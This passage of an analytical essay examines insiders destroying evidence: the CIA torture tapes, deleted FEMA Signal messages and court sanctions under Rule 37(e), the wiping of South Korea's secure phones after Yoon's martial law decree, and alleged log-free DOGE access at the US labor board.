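The main federal statute against destroying records is 18 U.S.C. § 1519, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal. It makes it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to knowingly destroy, alter, conceal or falsify a record with the intent to impede or influence an investigation or other matter within the jurisdiction of a federal department or agency. The statute also covers destruction in contemplation of an investigation that has not started, but it imposes no general duty to keep records.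 Section 1512(c) sets the same maximum penalty for corruptly destroying a record to keep it out of an official proceeding, such as a trial or a congressional hearing.

The department didn't explain Durham's decision or say which statutes he had considered. Michigan Public's *No Charges In Destruction Of CIA Interrogation Tapes* (2010) cited two people close to the investigation who said Durham had too little evidence for an indictment. Rodriguez had not testified before the grand jury. Mazzetti and Savage described the lawyers' approval as one obstacle to charges, and Morell later wrote in his memoir that it was the reason nobody was charged.

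That explanation fits the wording of the statutes. A prosecutor would have had to prove beyond reasonable doubt what Rodriguez intended. He had a motive unrelated to any investigation, protecting the interrogators, and he could say that lawyers had told him the act was legal. Some emails are evidence against him. One lawyer at the Counterterrorism Center, the part of the CIA that ran the interrogations, observed that commissions make broad demands for documents and might call for the tapes. But a lawyer's remark is weak evidence of what Rodriguez intended. The written record showed who had given the order and when, but it left room for doubt about his intent.

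An insider can easily get legal advice of this kind. Rodriguez's office took its questions to lawyers assigned to his own service and bypassed Rizzo, the agency's top lawyer. Rizzo wrote that he had never felt so "upset and betrayed" in 34 years at the CIA as when he learned what had happened. If a favourable opinion from a subordinate can defeat a charge, a 20-year maximum sentence adds very little to L, the loss the insider expects.

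The CIA's own discipline was milder still. Morell issued a letter of reprimand to Rodriguez, who had already retired. According to BloombergQuint's *CIA Defends Nominee Haspel's Role in Torture Tapes Destruction* (2018), Morell found no violation of agency regulations. He said he issued the reprimand because employees cannot ignore their superiors' direction, so he was punishing disobedience more than the loss of evidence. Rodriguez wrote that he would frame the letter if the agency ever gave him a copy. Morell found no fault with Haspel, who became director of the CIA in 2018.

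### A timer on the FEMA messages

After Hurricane Katrina, Congress barred the homeland security secretary from substantially reducing FEMA's functions. In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), under Secretary Kristi Noem, nevertheless told FEMA to let some on-call disaster workers' contracts lapse. Unions, local governments and public-interest groups that were already suing the administration over wider job cuts asked Judge Susan Illston in San Francisco to intervene. They said DHS planned to shrink FEMA from roughly 23,000 employees to 11,500 by the end of September. The government denied having made any final decision.

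Some of the officials involved had been using Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to discuss FEMA on their personal phones. Karen Evans, the acting head of FEMA, had created a group called "FEMA 2.0" and set its messages to delete automatically after four weeks. Its members included Joseph Guy, the DHS deputy chief of staff, and Kara Voorhies, a contractor who advised Noem on FEMA.

On 3 March Illston ordered the government to produce records quickly. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Expedited Discovery on Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the government's lawyer had just given her an account that differed markedly from Evans's sworn declaration. President Trump fired Noem two days later. The following Monday, Illston ordered a search of Noem's records, expressly including Signal, as E&E News' *Judge orders search of Noem, Lewandowski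 records* reported.

On 11 March Evans shortened the disappearing-message timer on the Signal group FEMA 2.0 from four weeks to one. Staff had received a reminder to preserve their messages the day before, according to The Daily Beast's *ICE Barbie's Goon Deliberately Destroyed Evidence*. She did not back up her Signal messages until 25 April. If members read their messages promptly, a backup on 11 March would have captured the group's conversation since about 11 February, while the 25 April backup could have captured only about the last week.

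On 22 April Illston ordered the government to search Guy's phone and authorised the plaintiffs to question him under oath. Two days later, government lawyers told the plaintiffs that Guy would leave federal employment on 30 April, after which they would need a subpoena to compel his attendance. On 30 April or 1 May, he wiped his Signal messages by reinstalling the app, which his lawyers said was an accident. He testified on 4 May that the phone had held nearly 30 group chats about FEMA, with 20 participants. Illston rejected his attempt to avoid a second session, writing in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Joseph Guy's Motion to Quash Subpoena and for Protective Order* (2026) that his timely departure should not shield him from questioning, particularly as his phone might have held the only copies of official messages.

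### What Rule 37(e) allows a judge to do

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) covers lost electronic information in civil lawsuits. The judge first decides whether a party should have preserved the information for a current or foreseeable lawsuit, and whether it was lost because that party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it. The rule provides no remedy if other evidence can restore or replace the information.

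If the information is gone for good, the judge may order measures to cure any harm to the other side, but no greater than necessary. The judge may impose heavier sanctions only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information. The judge may then presume that the lost information was unfavourable to that party, tell a jury that it may or must do so, or decide the whole case against that party.

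Even gross negligence is not enough for the presumption. The committee that drafted the current version, in force since 2015, explained that carelessly lost information might have helped either side, including the side that lost it. Deliberate destruction supports the presumption because people rarely take risks to destroy messages that would help them.

| | Rule 37(e) | 18 U.S.C. § 1519 |
|---|---|---|
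| Who can invoke it | The other party to a lawsuit | A federal prosecutor |
| When it applies | Once a lawsuit is under way or foreseeable | Once someone contemplates a federal investigation or similar matter |
| State of mind required | Intent to deprive the other party, for the heaviest sanctions | Knowing destruction, with intent to impede or influence the matter |
| Standard of proof | Usually more likely than not | Beyond reasonable doubt |
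| Consequence | From curative measures up to loss of the case | A fine and up to 20 years in prison |
| Who bears it | The party, which may be a whole government | The person who destroyed the record |

By June the government no longer disputed that officials should have kept the messages. According to Law & Crime's *DOJ lawyers were 'willfully blind' to or 'knowingly' hid discovery violations* (2026), the government argued that the loss was at most grossly negligent. That argument would have ruled out the presumption under Rule 37(e) if it succeeded.

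Illston rejected it on 11 September 2026, at least for Evans. Without a confession, she inferred intent from the circumstances. Evans had set up the group, invited the two people who mattered most to the case, and shortened the timer after the plaintiffs had named her as a defendant and while their emergency motion was pending. Evans had also once been the DHS official in charge of preserving records, and her own lawyer had called her an expert on Signal. Illston concluded that Evans acted with "intent to deprive" the plaintiffs of the messages (Burris, 2026, *Trump officials caught 'intentionally destroying' evidence during court battle*).

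Illston was nearly as critical of Guy. She called the timing of his deletion "highly suspect" and found it "not believable" that he did not know relevant messages were on his phone, but she did not find enough evidence that he intended to deprive the plaintiffs of them. Guy's timing looks worse than Evans's, because he deleted messages while under a court order to search for them, whereas Evans had changed a setting weeks earlier. But reinstalling an app has innocent explanations, and it is hard to think of one for shortening a deletion timer in the middle of a lawsuit. The different outcomes show how narrow the test is, and how much an official can gain by deleting messages in a way that also happens by accident.

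As a sanction on the government, Judge Illston will presume in further proceedings that the lost messages would have supported the plaintiffs' account of who ordered the cuts. She also barred the government from relying on earlier testimony that denied the plan to shrink FEMA drastically or DHS's part in it, according to CP24's *Judge rules Trump administration order to fire FEMA staffers was illegal* (2026). Barring the testimony matters because the plaintiffs could no longer use the officials' own messages to challenge it. Illston also ordered the government to pay the attorney fees from dealing with the deletions, according to RadarOnline's *Fired 'ICE Barbie' Kristi Noem's Top Aide Caught Deliberately Deleting Potentially Crucial* (2026).

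In a separate opinion the same day, Illston ruled that the plan itself was unlawful. Press accounts do not suggest that she needed the presumption to reach that ruling. Evans had testified that Guy told her to include an option for a 50% cut, and Illston found no evidence of a reasoned decision behind the change in policy. The Los Angeles Times' *Federal judge rules Trump administration plan for 50% FEMA staffing cuts was unlawful* (2026) reported that she ordered no specific remedy and told the two sides to work one out. The government had not carried out the full cut, and FEMA had already rehired some of those it had dismissed. September's press coverage mentioned no appeal, but this does not mean that the government accepted the rulings, because parties usually cannot appeal before an injunction or a final judgment.

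### How far a presumption removes the incentive to erase

Without a presumption, a defendant can win a case by erasing a damaging message, because the plaintiffs have to prove their claims and can no longer quote it. Under a presumption, the judge treats the missing message as evidence against whoever erased it, even though nobody can say what it contained.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plaintiffs have a 90% chance of winning if an agency produces its messages and a 40% chance without them. If courts never penalise deletion, deleting the messages lowers the plaintiffs' chance by 50 percentage points. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the judge learns of the deletion, finds intent and applies a presumption that hurts the agency as much as the messages would have. The plaintiffs' chance after a deletion is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 65%, so deleting the messages lowers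 their chance by 25 points instead of 50.

An agency with damning messages can still do better by deleting them. A presumption that only replaces the lost messages cannot leave the agency worse off than handing them over would have, and the deletion might go unpunished. Even if the judge ruled for the plaintiffs outright whenever she found intent, she would have to find it more than five times in six before deletion left the agency worse off on average. The agency therefore needs some other reason to keep the messages, such as a personal penalty for the official who would delete them.

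The rule works much better on an agency whose messages are harmless. If producing them would leave the plaintiffs with a 20% chance of winning, deleting them would raise it to 65% on the same assumptions. Agencies with nothing to hide therefore have a strong reason to keep their records, which makes a deliberate deletion more suspicious.

The FEMA case is weakest on personal penalties. Illston sanctioned the government as a party, and there is no sign that the sanctions affected Evans personally. Fifteen days before the ruling, DHS had announced that she would lead its work on an anti-fraud task force. According to The Daily Beast's *Disgraced ICE Barbie Goon Handed Top Fraud Job*, the department "strongly" disagreed with the judge's description of her conduct, said she had made every effort to comply, and declined to say whether it had disciplined her. Only a federal prosecutor could charge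 her under § 1519 or § 1512(c), and the Justice Department, which employs those prosecutors, was defending the government in the lawsuit. The plaintiffs had accused its lawyers of being at best "willfully blind" to the deletions.

The main advantage of a presumption is that a judge can apply it in her own reasoning about the case, without a prosecutor or any cooperation from the government. That also makes it depend on her independence, and it would have been worthless if the officials who deleted the messages had been able to choose the judge. Federal judges hold office for life, so the administration could not remove Illston for ruling against it, although a higher court may still reverse her.

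Presuming that a missing record was damaging is also useful only in a case where the record would have helped to prove something. In its lawsuit against the CIA, the ACLU wanted the documents themselves. A court later found that the agency had been legally obliged to preserve the tapes, but presuming that they were damaging would have given the ACLU nothing to publish. In the Moussaoui case, the judge was independent and had asked the right question, but the CIA concealed the tapes from her. By the time the New York Times revealed that the CIA had destroyed them, the court had sentenced Moussaoui to life in prison.

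In the FEMA case, the plaintiffs learned of the missing messages because some of the people who had exchanged them did not hide the evidence. Voorhies handed over considerable material showing that Evans and Guy used Signal. A notice in the FEMA 2.0 chat recorded the four-week timer, and Guy described his own groups under oath. If Voorhies had produced nothing and Guy had avoided testifying, Illston might not have known that there were missing messages to make a presumption about.

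## South Korea's secure phones after the 2024 martial law decree

Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in a televised address. Soldiers and police blockaded the National Assembly, but enough lawmakers got through to vote the decree down. Martial law lasted about six hours, according to Khaleej Times' *South Korea cuts ex-president Yoon Suk Yeol's jail term for drone flights* (2026). The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, which suspended him from office, and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025, according to Mediafax's *A prosecutor seeks the death penalty for the former South Korean president*. In February 2026 a court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection. He has appealed, and UA.News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence* gives 26 January 2027 as the date of the appeal ruling.

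Investigators needed to know what Yoon had told his officials on the night of the decree. At least two of them say he gave them orders over encrypted phones, and his bodyguards ran the server for those phones. Records of the calls survived on the server, but police obtained them only after Yoon had lost the presidency.

### A server that Yoon's bodyguards ran

The Presidential Security Service managed a system of phones secured against eavesdropping. Yoon, military commanders, police chiefs and intelligence officials had these phones. Park Jong-joon headed the service, and Kim Sung-hoon was his deputy.

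The handset stored a call list and other data, while the server stored call records and automatically deleted them every two days, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Secure Encrypted Phone Server Records Related to 'Yoon Arrest Prevention'*. The service could also delete a user's account from the server, which erased the data on the handset. Korean newspapers call this a remote logout. In The Asia Business Daily's *Police Complete Acquisition of Secure Phone Server in Insurrection Case*, a police investigator compared it to a factory reset.

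The guards had a defensible reason to delete things quickly, because security rules class the phones as cipher equipment and an official interpretation treats each user's ID as a secret. Quick deletion also made the system convenient for anyone who wanted a conversation to leave no trace, and the server could clear its records without anyone giving an improper order.

### The deletions of December 2024

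By 4 December, Yoon already faced an impeachment motion and a criminal complaint accusing him of insurrection. Over the next two days, prosecutors, police and the Corruption Investigation Office, which investigates high-ranking officials, began work on the case. On the night of 5 December, Seoul's police chief, Kim Bong-sik, told Park that he wanted to return his secure phone. Park had a secretary collect it and pass it to the head of the service's support division, according to Money Today's *Park Jong-joon acquitted at first trial over "secure phone deletion"* (2026).

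On 6 December Hong Jang-won, deputy director of the National Intelligence Service, testified before the Assembly's intelligence committee. He said Yoon had called him on the secure phone at 10:53 p.m. on the night of the decree and told him to "round everyone up", the Dong-A Ilbo reported. Hong also showed a picture of his phone's call list. The picture reached the press and exposed the ID of Yoon's phone.

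Park asked Hong's superior, the intelligence director Cho Tae-yong, whether he could get Hong's phone back. The security service then logged the phone out remotely. The same day, it also logged out Yoon's phone and the one the Seoul police chief had returned. The logouts erased the data on all three handsets, but the picture of Hong's call list survived because newspapers already had copies.

The next day Yoon told Park to delete the data of the phone system's outside subscribers. Newspim's *Park Jong-joon acquitted over "secure phone deletion"* (2026) reports that Park did not carry out the order and replied that the data would be deleted automatically in two days. By refusing this way, Park also let Yoon know that he had little to worry about. Yoon then took the matter up with Kim Sung-hoon and left Park out.

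Yoon wanted Kim to deal with the phones of three generals, who commanded the special forces, the troops defending the capital and military counterintelligence. Kim passed the order down. Staff wrote documents about it, and the head of the support division later gave investigators a statement. The order to delete records left this evidence because it had to go through people who did not want sole responsibility for it.

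### Five months without access

On 8 December police came to search the official residence of Yoon's defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, inside the compound that the security service guarded. Article 110 of the Criminal Procedure Act requires the consent of the person in charge before anyone searches a place that holds military secrets. Park had asked for legal advice beforehand, but the answers were unclear. He let one investigator in to watch staff collect items for the police. The investigator was blindfolded on the way because the compound was a security zone.

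Yoon heard about this from Kim Sung-hoon and phoned Park in a rage. Park later testified that the scolding became widely known in the service. He concluded that the president would crush anyone who contradicted him about searches, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *"I told you not to let them in!"*, which reconstructs the guards' conduct from court records. After that, Park did as Yoon wanted.

Kim Sung-hoon was more enthusiastic. When the president's wife, Kim Keon Hee, asked him whether the guards could still refuse a search if the Assembly passed a special prosecutor law, he assured her that existing law let them block even stronger measures.

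Investigators obtained a warrant for Yoon's arrest on 30 December. On 3 January 2025 guards and 114 soldiers formed a human chain to keep them out, and guards seized one prosecutor by the collar. The service's legal officer and a seconded military lawyer had told its leaders that blocking the warrant would be a crime. Yoon had meanwhile told the guards that his approval ratings were rising and they only had to "hold out until Lunar New Year", according to testimony from Kim Sung-hoon in Financial News' *Yoon instructed, 'Since approval ratings are rising, just hold out'* (2025).

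Park resigned about a week after the standoff, leaving Kim Sung-hoon in charge. Later in January, investigators arrested Yoon and prosecutors indicted him in detention. He was the first sitting South Korean president to be arrested or indicted (Xinhua, *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years*, 2026). Forensic work on the server did not begin until 30 April, more than three months later and after the Constitutional Court had removed Yoon from office.

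### What the server still held

Police and the security service did the forensic work together. By 12 May, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Investigators partially recover encrypted Presidential Security Service records in Yoon probe* (2025), police had recovered part of the records but were still negotiating with the service about what it would hand over. The work covered only the obstruction of Yoon's arrest, not the decree itself. Police were considering whether to have Yoon or Kim Sung-hoon watch the process, so that neither could later challenge the evidence on procedural grounds.

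Police soon gained wider access to the records. On 23 May they announced that they had recovered most of the automatically deleted records and that the service had voluntarily given them what they needed for the obstruction case. By 29 May they had all the call records and related data from 1 March 2024 onward and were using them in the insurrection investigation. Two months later, a special prosecutor on a separate case also planned to examine the secure-phone records of Yoon and his wife, according to Financial News' *Chae Sang-byeong Special Prosecutor to Examine Yoon and Kim Geon-hee's Secret Phone* (2025).

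The automatic deletion had evidently hidden the records without destroying them, since some were still recoverable almost fourteen months after the server was supposed to have cleared them. Park's lawyers later claimed that he had known in December that forensic work could restore the records, and that he had ordered staff never to touch the server. If this account is true, Park knew that recoverable records existed, whereas Poindexter had behaved during Iran–Contra as if there were no copies.

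The server's logs also recorded the remote logouts of 6 December. Police announced this on 26 May, 171 days after the logouts. The system was therefore tamper-evident in a narrow sense, but the only people who could read the logs worked for the organisation that had deleted the data.

It is less clear how much data the remote logouts permanently destroyed. At Park's trial, prosecutors called the lost handset data practically the only objective evidence that teams had gone to the Assembly to arrest people. That is hard to reconcile with the recovery of most of the server's records, unless the handsets held something that the server did not. Testimony supplied some of the missing evidence. The national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, testified that he clearly remembered Yoon ordering him to arrest lawmakers, and Financial News' *Jo Jiho* (2025) reports six secure-phone calls between the two men.

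### The rulings on Yoon, Park and Kim

Courts have ruled in the cases of three men. Park's case concerns the remote logouts of 6 December, while Yoon's and Kim Sung-hoon's concern the later order about the three generals' phones. Yoon's and Kim's sentences also cover other crimes.

| Defendant | Conduct involving the phones | Trial court | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon Suk Yeol | Ordered Kim to deal with the generals' phone records | Guilty, 16 January 2026: five years in all | Upheld 29 April 2026 and raised to seven years; final on 9 July 2026 |
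| Park Jong-joon | Approved the remote logouts | Acquitted, 21 May 2026 | Guilty, 14 October 2026: one year |
| Kim Sung-hoon | Passed Yoon's order to staff | Guilty, 9 July 2026: five years in all | Upheld 28 October 2026 |

The Seoul Central District Court held that the secure phones and their call lists were presidential records, and that the law on military secrets did not prevent investigators from searching them. It found that Yoon gave Kim the order to prepare for investigations of himself and the generals, according to Hankyung Magazine's *Yoon Suk Yeol sentenced to five years for "obstructing arrest"*. Yoon had denied in court ordering anyone to delete the server.

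The Seoul High Court agreed about the order and treated it as instigating a breach of the Presidential Security Act (Seoul Shinmun, 2026). It also overturned acquittals on unrelated points, including false information that Yoon had his staff give foreign journalists (Jung, 2026, *Appeals court raises Yoon's term to 7 years*), so the two extra years should not be read as a punishment for deleting evidence. The Supreme Court dismissed all appeals in July. Yoon's lawyers said they would bring a constitutional complaint (Kapoor, 2026, *South Korea top court upholds Yoon's 7-year sentence*).

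In Park's case, both courts accepted that he approved the logouts, but his intent was disputed. He said he was responding to a security breach. Hong had exposed the president's phone ID, and an officer at the intelligence service had called to suggest protective measures. The trial court found this plausible because Park's staff had proposed deleting the accounts, he had consulted the intelligence director, and deletion was the most effective option they considered. The judges doubted that deletion was the proper response, but they would not infer from a poor choice that he wanted to destroy evidence.

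They gave two further reasons. If Park had been trying to hide evidence, he would presumably have wiped the national police chief's phone as well as the Seoul chief's, but he wiped only the Seoul chief's. He had also declined Yoon's order on 7 December, after which Yoon bypassed him.

On appeal, prosecutors argued that it was enough for Park to have known that the phones held evidence in someone else's criminal case and accepted that it would disappear, even if he did not want it to. That is a lower bar than in the case of the CIA's tapes, where US prosecutors would have had to prove intent to impede an investigation. The Korean prosecutors also said that staff had tested an account deletion beforehand and reported that it would erase the handset, according to Newspim's report of the closing arguments. Park's lawyers denied that anyone had told him it would, according to Newspim's account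 of the first appeal hearing.

The High Court sided with the prosecutors. Park knew that Yoon and the Seoul police chief had used their phones to communicate, and he approved the deletion knowing that it would erase the phones' contents. Segye Ilbo's *Park Jong-joon found guilty on appeal over secure-phone deletion* quotes the judges as saying that he had therefore accepted the destruction of evidence in the insurrection case. The Korea Times' *High court overturns acquittal of ex-PSS chief over phone data deletion* reports that he received a one-year sentence. The prosecutors had asked for three years.

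The reversal is most convincing on the Seoul police chief's phone. Hong's picture did not expose that phone, and its owner had offered to return it the night before Hong testified. Even the trial court called the circumstances of the return somewhat unusual. The other two handsets could be both security risks and evidence, and the service could have copied their data before deleting the accounts. Park's refusal on 7 December counts in his favour, but it concerned different records.

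Kim Sung-hoon also said he had acted for security, because the generals had been suspended from duty. The courts had more evidence in his case. According to Newspim's report of the October ruling, the High Court relied on the support chief's statement and the staff's documents to find that Kim meant to delete the call records or keep investigators from seeing them. His order also departed from the service's normal practice. Most of the ruling dealt with his leading role in resisting the arrest warrants, so there is no way to tell how much of his five-year sentence was for the order about the phones.

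The same court cut Park's separate sentence for obstructing the arrest from four years to three. The judges gave him credit for resigning, which they thought had made other guards less willing to resist the second warrant.

### How far access depended on Yoon's fall

The security service gave police the recovered records voluntarily; no new statute or court order required it to. Its server held the same military secrets in May as in December, but control of the service had changed. Yoon was no longer president, and by 12 May newspapers were describing Kim Sung-hoon as the service's former deputy chief.

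The order of events does not prove that Yoon's removal was decisive. He was suspended on 14 December and detained in January, but police still had to wait until the end of April. Kim's departure may have mattered more, since a suspended president could obstruct the police only through guards who obeyed him. The law was also less settled in December than it is now. It was July 2026 before a court ruled that Article 110 requires the consent of the security service's chief, and that he could refuse only if a search would harm vital national interests. Still, the service's leaders ignored their own lawyers' clear advice about the arrest warrant, so it seems unlikely that a clearer statute would have got police into the server room.

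The server therefore contributed nothing to Yoon's removal. Prosecutors said at Park's trial that the deleted data could have been key evidence in the impeachment, but the Constitutional Court ruled before anyone had recovered any call records. The court didn't need them to know that Yoon had declared martial law on television and sent soldiers to the Assembly. His removal for those public acts then led to the release of the records. Evidence held by an insider's own guards may be out of reach until the insider loses power.

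In the deterrence condition, r is the chance that surviving evidence reaches a recipient. It was close to zero while loyal guards held the server and rose sharply once they left. This does almost nothing to deter the leader, because nobody sees the records if he succeeds. If he fails, he already faces life in prison for what everybody saw, and a conviction over phone records adds little to his loss.

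His subordinates are in a different position, because a deputy who passes on an order to delete something may have committed no other crime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such an official would have a 60% chance of conviction if the president fell and none if the president survived. On the night of the decree, the official might put the chance of a fall at 20%, which makes his own risk 12%. Four days later, with the decree defeated and impeachment under way, he might put it at 70%, which raises his risk to 42%. Subordinates therefore have more to fear from the evidence as the leader weakens, which is also when he most needs their help hiding it.

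Park's behaviour only partly fits this. He stalled Yoon on 7 December, but in January, when Yoon had far less power, he went against his own lawyers' advice and blocked a court warrant. Yoon's anger seems to have influenced Park more than the distant prospect of a trial, at least until he resigned.

### Had the decree held

Mediafax reports that the court that sentenced Yoon for insurrection found he had tried to take over the legislature, arrest his opponents and rule unchecked for a "considerable period". If he had succeeded, the server and its records would have stayed hidden with the security service, and most of the people able to act on the records would have lost the power to do so. Hong would have had no committee to testify to, and the Assembly could not have impeached Yoon or created a special prosecutor.

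Investigators recovered call data more than a year old, so a government that replaced Yoon after a short dictatorship could perhaps have recovered the server's records too. But this depended on nobody overwriting or removing the disks, and a president secure in power would have had plenty of time to order either. The server would have done almost nothing to restrain Yoon while he ruled.

The guards refused to open the server, so only a full copy held by someone else, not just a hash, would have shown whom Yoon had called. A list of the president's calls is valuable to North Korea, so the state would have to trust the holder with secrets. The intelligence service was the obvious candidate but a poor one. Its director helped log out Hong's phone and later stood trial, defending the deletion as a security measure, according to Segye Ilbo's *Former security chief calls deletion of secure-phone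 data a "security measure"*.

A court could have kept an encrypted copy of the records under seal, with the key split among several judges. This would have protected the records from the guards and most spies, but it would have restrained Yoon only if the judges had stayed free and willing to use the copy under martial law. The copy that got out of Yoon's control in December 2024 was the picture of Hong's call list, which reached the public through the kind of leak that the security rules are meant to prevent.

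## Disputed access without logs at the US labor board

The South Korean police knew that the phone server had kept call records, but they had to wait for access. Investigators at the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a US federal agency, need logs that may never have existed.

The National Labor Relations Board investigates and rules on unfair labor practices by employers and unions, and runs elections on union representation. Its case-management system, NxGen, holds witness testimony, personal details of union supporters and companies' confidential information. In April 2025 Daniel Berulis, an engineer in its IT department, alleged that staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had obtained unrestricted accounts on the board's systems in early March. He said that about 10 gigabytes of data then appeared to leave those systems, and that the logs that should have shown who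 sent it were missing. The board denies giving DOGE any access at the time.

President Trump created DOGE in January 2025 to cut costs and modernise federal computing, and Elon Musk effectively led it. Trump's order told agency heads to give DOGE full and prompt access to unclassified records and IT systems, so anyone from DOGE who used the labor board's systems in March would probably have been an insider with permission to use them. Musk also had an interest in the board's work because his company SpaceX was suing to have the board's structure declared unconstitutional.

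### The reported instruction to keep no records

Berulis made his allegations in a sworn declaration dated 14 April 2025. His lawyers sent it as part of Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Cyber Security Breach and Data Exfiltration through DOGE Systems* (2025) to the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee and to the Office of Special Counsel, which handles whistleblower complaints from federal employees. NPR made the story public the next day in *A whistleblower's disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data* (2025).

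According to Berulis, DOGE staff arrived at the board's headquarters on about 3 March. That day an assistant chief information officer told him by phone about an instruction to create their accounts without following the usual procedure and with "no logs or records made" of the accounts. Berulis does not say who gave the instruction, and his evidence for it is second-hand.

NPR reported that DOGE staff asked the board not to log their activities. The instruction in the declaration is narrower and covers only records of the accounts. Missing account records would still matter, because an activity log is much less useful if nobody can tell who used an account that appears in it.

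Berulis says DOGE required accounts at the highest level, above the chief information officer's. He himself could get powerful access for an hour at most, and only with approval and a stated reason. He compares that access to running one company inside an office building, and the DOGE accounts to owning the building and controlling its sign-in logs and security cameras. Someone with such an account can restrict, redirect or sometimes delete the system's logs. The board had more limited roles for auditors, but he says that using those instead was not open to discussion.

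### Missing logs, outgoing data and a higher bill

Around 5 March, Berulis noticed a large gap in the records of recently created network resources and found a monitoring tool switched off. Developers told him they had seen odd activity in the NxGen database, but neither he nor they could find logs for the period.

He then looked for indirect signs. A chart of network traffic showed a large outgoing spike without the incoming traffic that a software update would have produced. He estimated that about 10 gigabytes of data had left. That would be less than 0.1% of the more than 10 terabytes the board stores, but 10 gigabytes of text is equivalent to a full set of encyclopedias.

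The board's cloud computing bill had also risen 8% in a month, although it listed no new items. Berulis thought someone might have created an expensive resource, used it and quickly removed it, or changed an existing one without approval. Microsoft hosted the systems and billed the board for them, so even someone with full control of the board's accounts could not easily have edited the bill. But the total does not show who caused the increase, and Berulis does not say how much the bill normally varied.

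He also reports that someone had changed security settings without any paperwork, and that a scan turned up two powerful accounts whose origin his team did not know. He says somebody using an IP address in Russia tried more than 20 times to log in to one of the new accounts, apparently with the right password, and the system blocked every attempt. Experts told NPR that a few failed logins from Russia prove little on their own.

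One piece of evidence from outside the board is a project called "NxGenBdoorExtract", which appeared on a DOGE engineer's public page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Experts told NPR that the name suggested a back door, or hidden way in, for extracting files from NxGen. The engineer made the project private before Berulis could see the code, and NPR could not recover it. The name suggests that someone at DOGE was interested in NxGen, but it does not show that anyone ran the program there.

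Berulis writes that it is impossible to prove exactly what data left, and he asks for an investigation. Russ Handorf, a former FBI cybersecurity specialist who reviewed Berulis's technical records, called them alarming and told NPR that nobody could definitively prove who was responsible without an investigation.

An investigator would also have questions for Berulis. He says he cannot tell which accounts DOGE used or when they were created, yet he also says that many of the Russian login attempts came within 15 minutes of DOGE engineers creating the accounts. He may have learned the times from a colleague, but he does not say how he knows them. He also reports a roughly tenfold rise in one kind of network request, while NPR's story reported a thousandfold rise.

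### The board's denial

Tim Bearese, the board's acting press secretary, told NPR that DOGE had neither requested nor received access to its systems. He said the board had investigated after Berulis raised his concerns and had "determined that no breach of agency systems occurred". Board officials later told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that DOGE first contacted them on 15 April 2025, the day of NPR's story (GAO, *Department of Government Efficiency*, 2026).

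If the officials are right, nobody from DOGE could have visited the board in early March. That part of the dispute does not depend on computer logs. Berulis says he and others saw a black SUV and a police escort enter the garage, and that building security let the visitors in. The guards, the police and the colleagues he names in his declaration should be able to confirm or contradict him.

The board's own inquiry is hard to assess because neither NPR nor FedScoop, a news site on government technology, reports who conducted it or which records they used. If the logs were as incomplete as Berulis says, finding no trace of a breach in them would be weak evidence that none occurred. In May 2025 the board rejected requests for documents, citing an "active, ongoing investigation" into the same events. FedScoop's *National Labor Relations Board watchdog investigating DOGE, potential data breach*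 reports that the board did not clarify whether this was its inspector general's investigation or another one.

An agency can also deny something sincerely and be wrong. In March 2025, Social Security officials told a court that they had safeguards against anyone integrating private servers with the agency's systems. FedScoop's *DOGE likely violated order on Social Security data, court filing shows* reported that a later records review found DOGE staff had shared data through an outside commercial server without the officials' knowledge. The agency still maintained that its statements had been accurate.

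At the Treasury, a DOGE employee sent unencrypted information about foreign aid payments to two associates at another agency without approval. The Treasury discovered this only when it examined his laptop after he left, partly because its monitoring tools did not check for data going to other agencies, according to Government Executive's *Treasury missed security controls in giving DOGE system access, GAO finds* (2026). Both cases are reasons not to treat the NLRB's denial as conclusive, though neither is evidence of what happened there.

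Erie Meyer, who resigned as chief technology officer of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in February 2025, made an allegation that more closely resembles Berulis's. She told NPR that DOGE staff at the bureau had turned off audit and event logs. If she is right, the reported instruction at the NLRB is more believable.

### What GAO could check

GAO examined the period from 16 April to 25 July 2025, when two DOGE staff members were officially on loan to the board. They asked for access to seven human-resources systems. The board created accounts for both on 24 April and approved access to two of the systems. One of the staff members was to be able to purge documents from personnel files. But neither collected a laptop, and GAO found no sign-ins in the logs of their main network accounts.

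This is good evidence about those two people in those months, because they needed the network accounts to reach the other systems. It does not cover March, because GAO left out everything before 16 April to avoid overlapping with the inspector general's work. NxGen was also not among the seven systems. Government Executive reported that Whistleblower Aid, which represents Berulis, complained that the report therefore could not address his allegations. GAO also started from accounts that the board had on record, so it would have missed any account that staff created without recording it, which is what Berulis alleges they did.

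GAO could not verify how much access the two employees had, even during the period it reviewed. In August 2025, before GAO asked to see the systems, the board deleted all of the employees' accounts except their main network accounts. GAO had to rely on the board's paperwork and interviews with board staff.

Wired went further in July 2026, reporting that the deletion had eliminated the records of what DOGE staff accessed and when (as extracted in beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted*, 2026). GAO's footnotes do not support this. The network accounts' sign-in logs survived, and GAO checked them. The deletion also could not have erased evidence about March, because the board did not create those accounts until April.

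The board's inspector general, its internal watchdog, is investigating the events of March. Her investigation was open by May 2025, and Government Executive reported in April 2026 that her office had confirmed it was continuing. Wired still called it ongoing in July, so the office had published no findings after more than a year. The NLRB Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026) mentions closing one investigation by the end of March 2026, but that must have been a different case.

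### What a missing log proves

The gap in the logs would look the same whether someone switched off logging in March to hide what they were doing, an engineer switched it off by mistake while changing something else, or the board never logged this activity reliably.

Berulis gives evidence for more than one of these explanations. He says such a gap should not occur on the board's cloud platform except in a disaster, which is evidence against poor routine logging. But he also says that tools for analysing outgoing traffic were misconfigured or missing, that the board lacked a central system for managing security events, and that it had too many generic administrative accounts whose use nobody reviewed.

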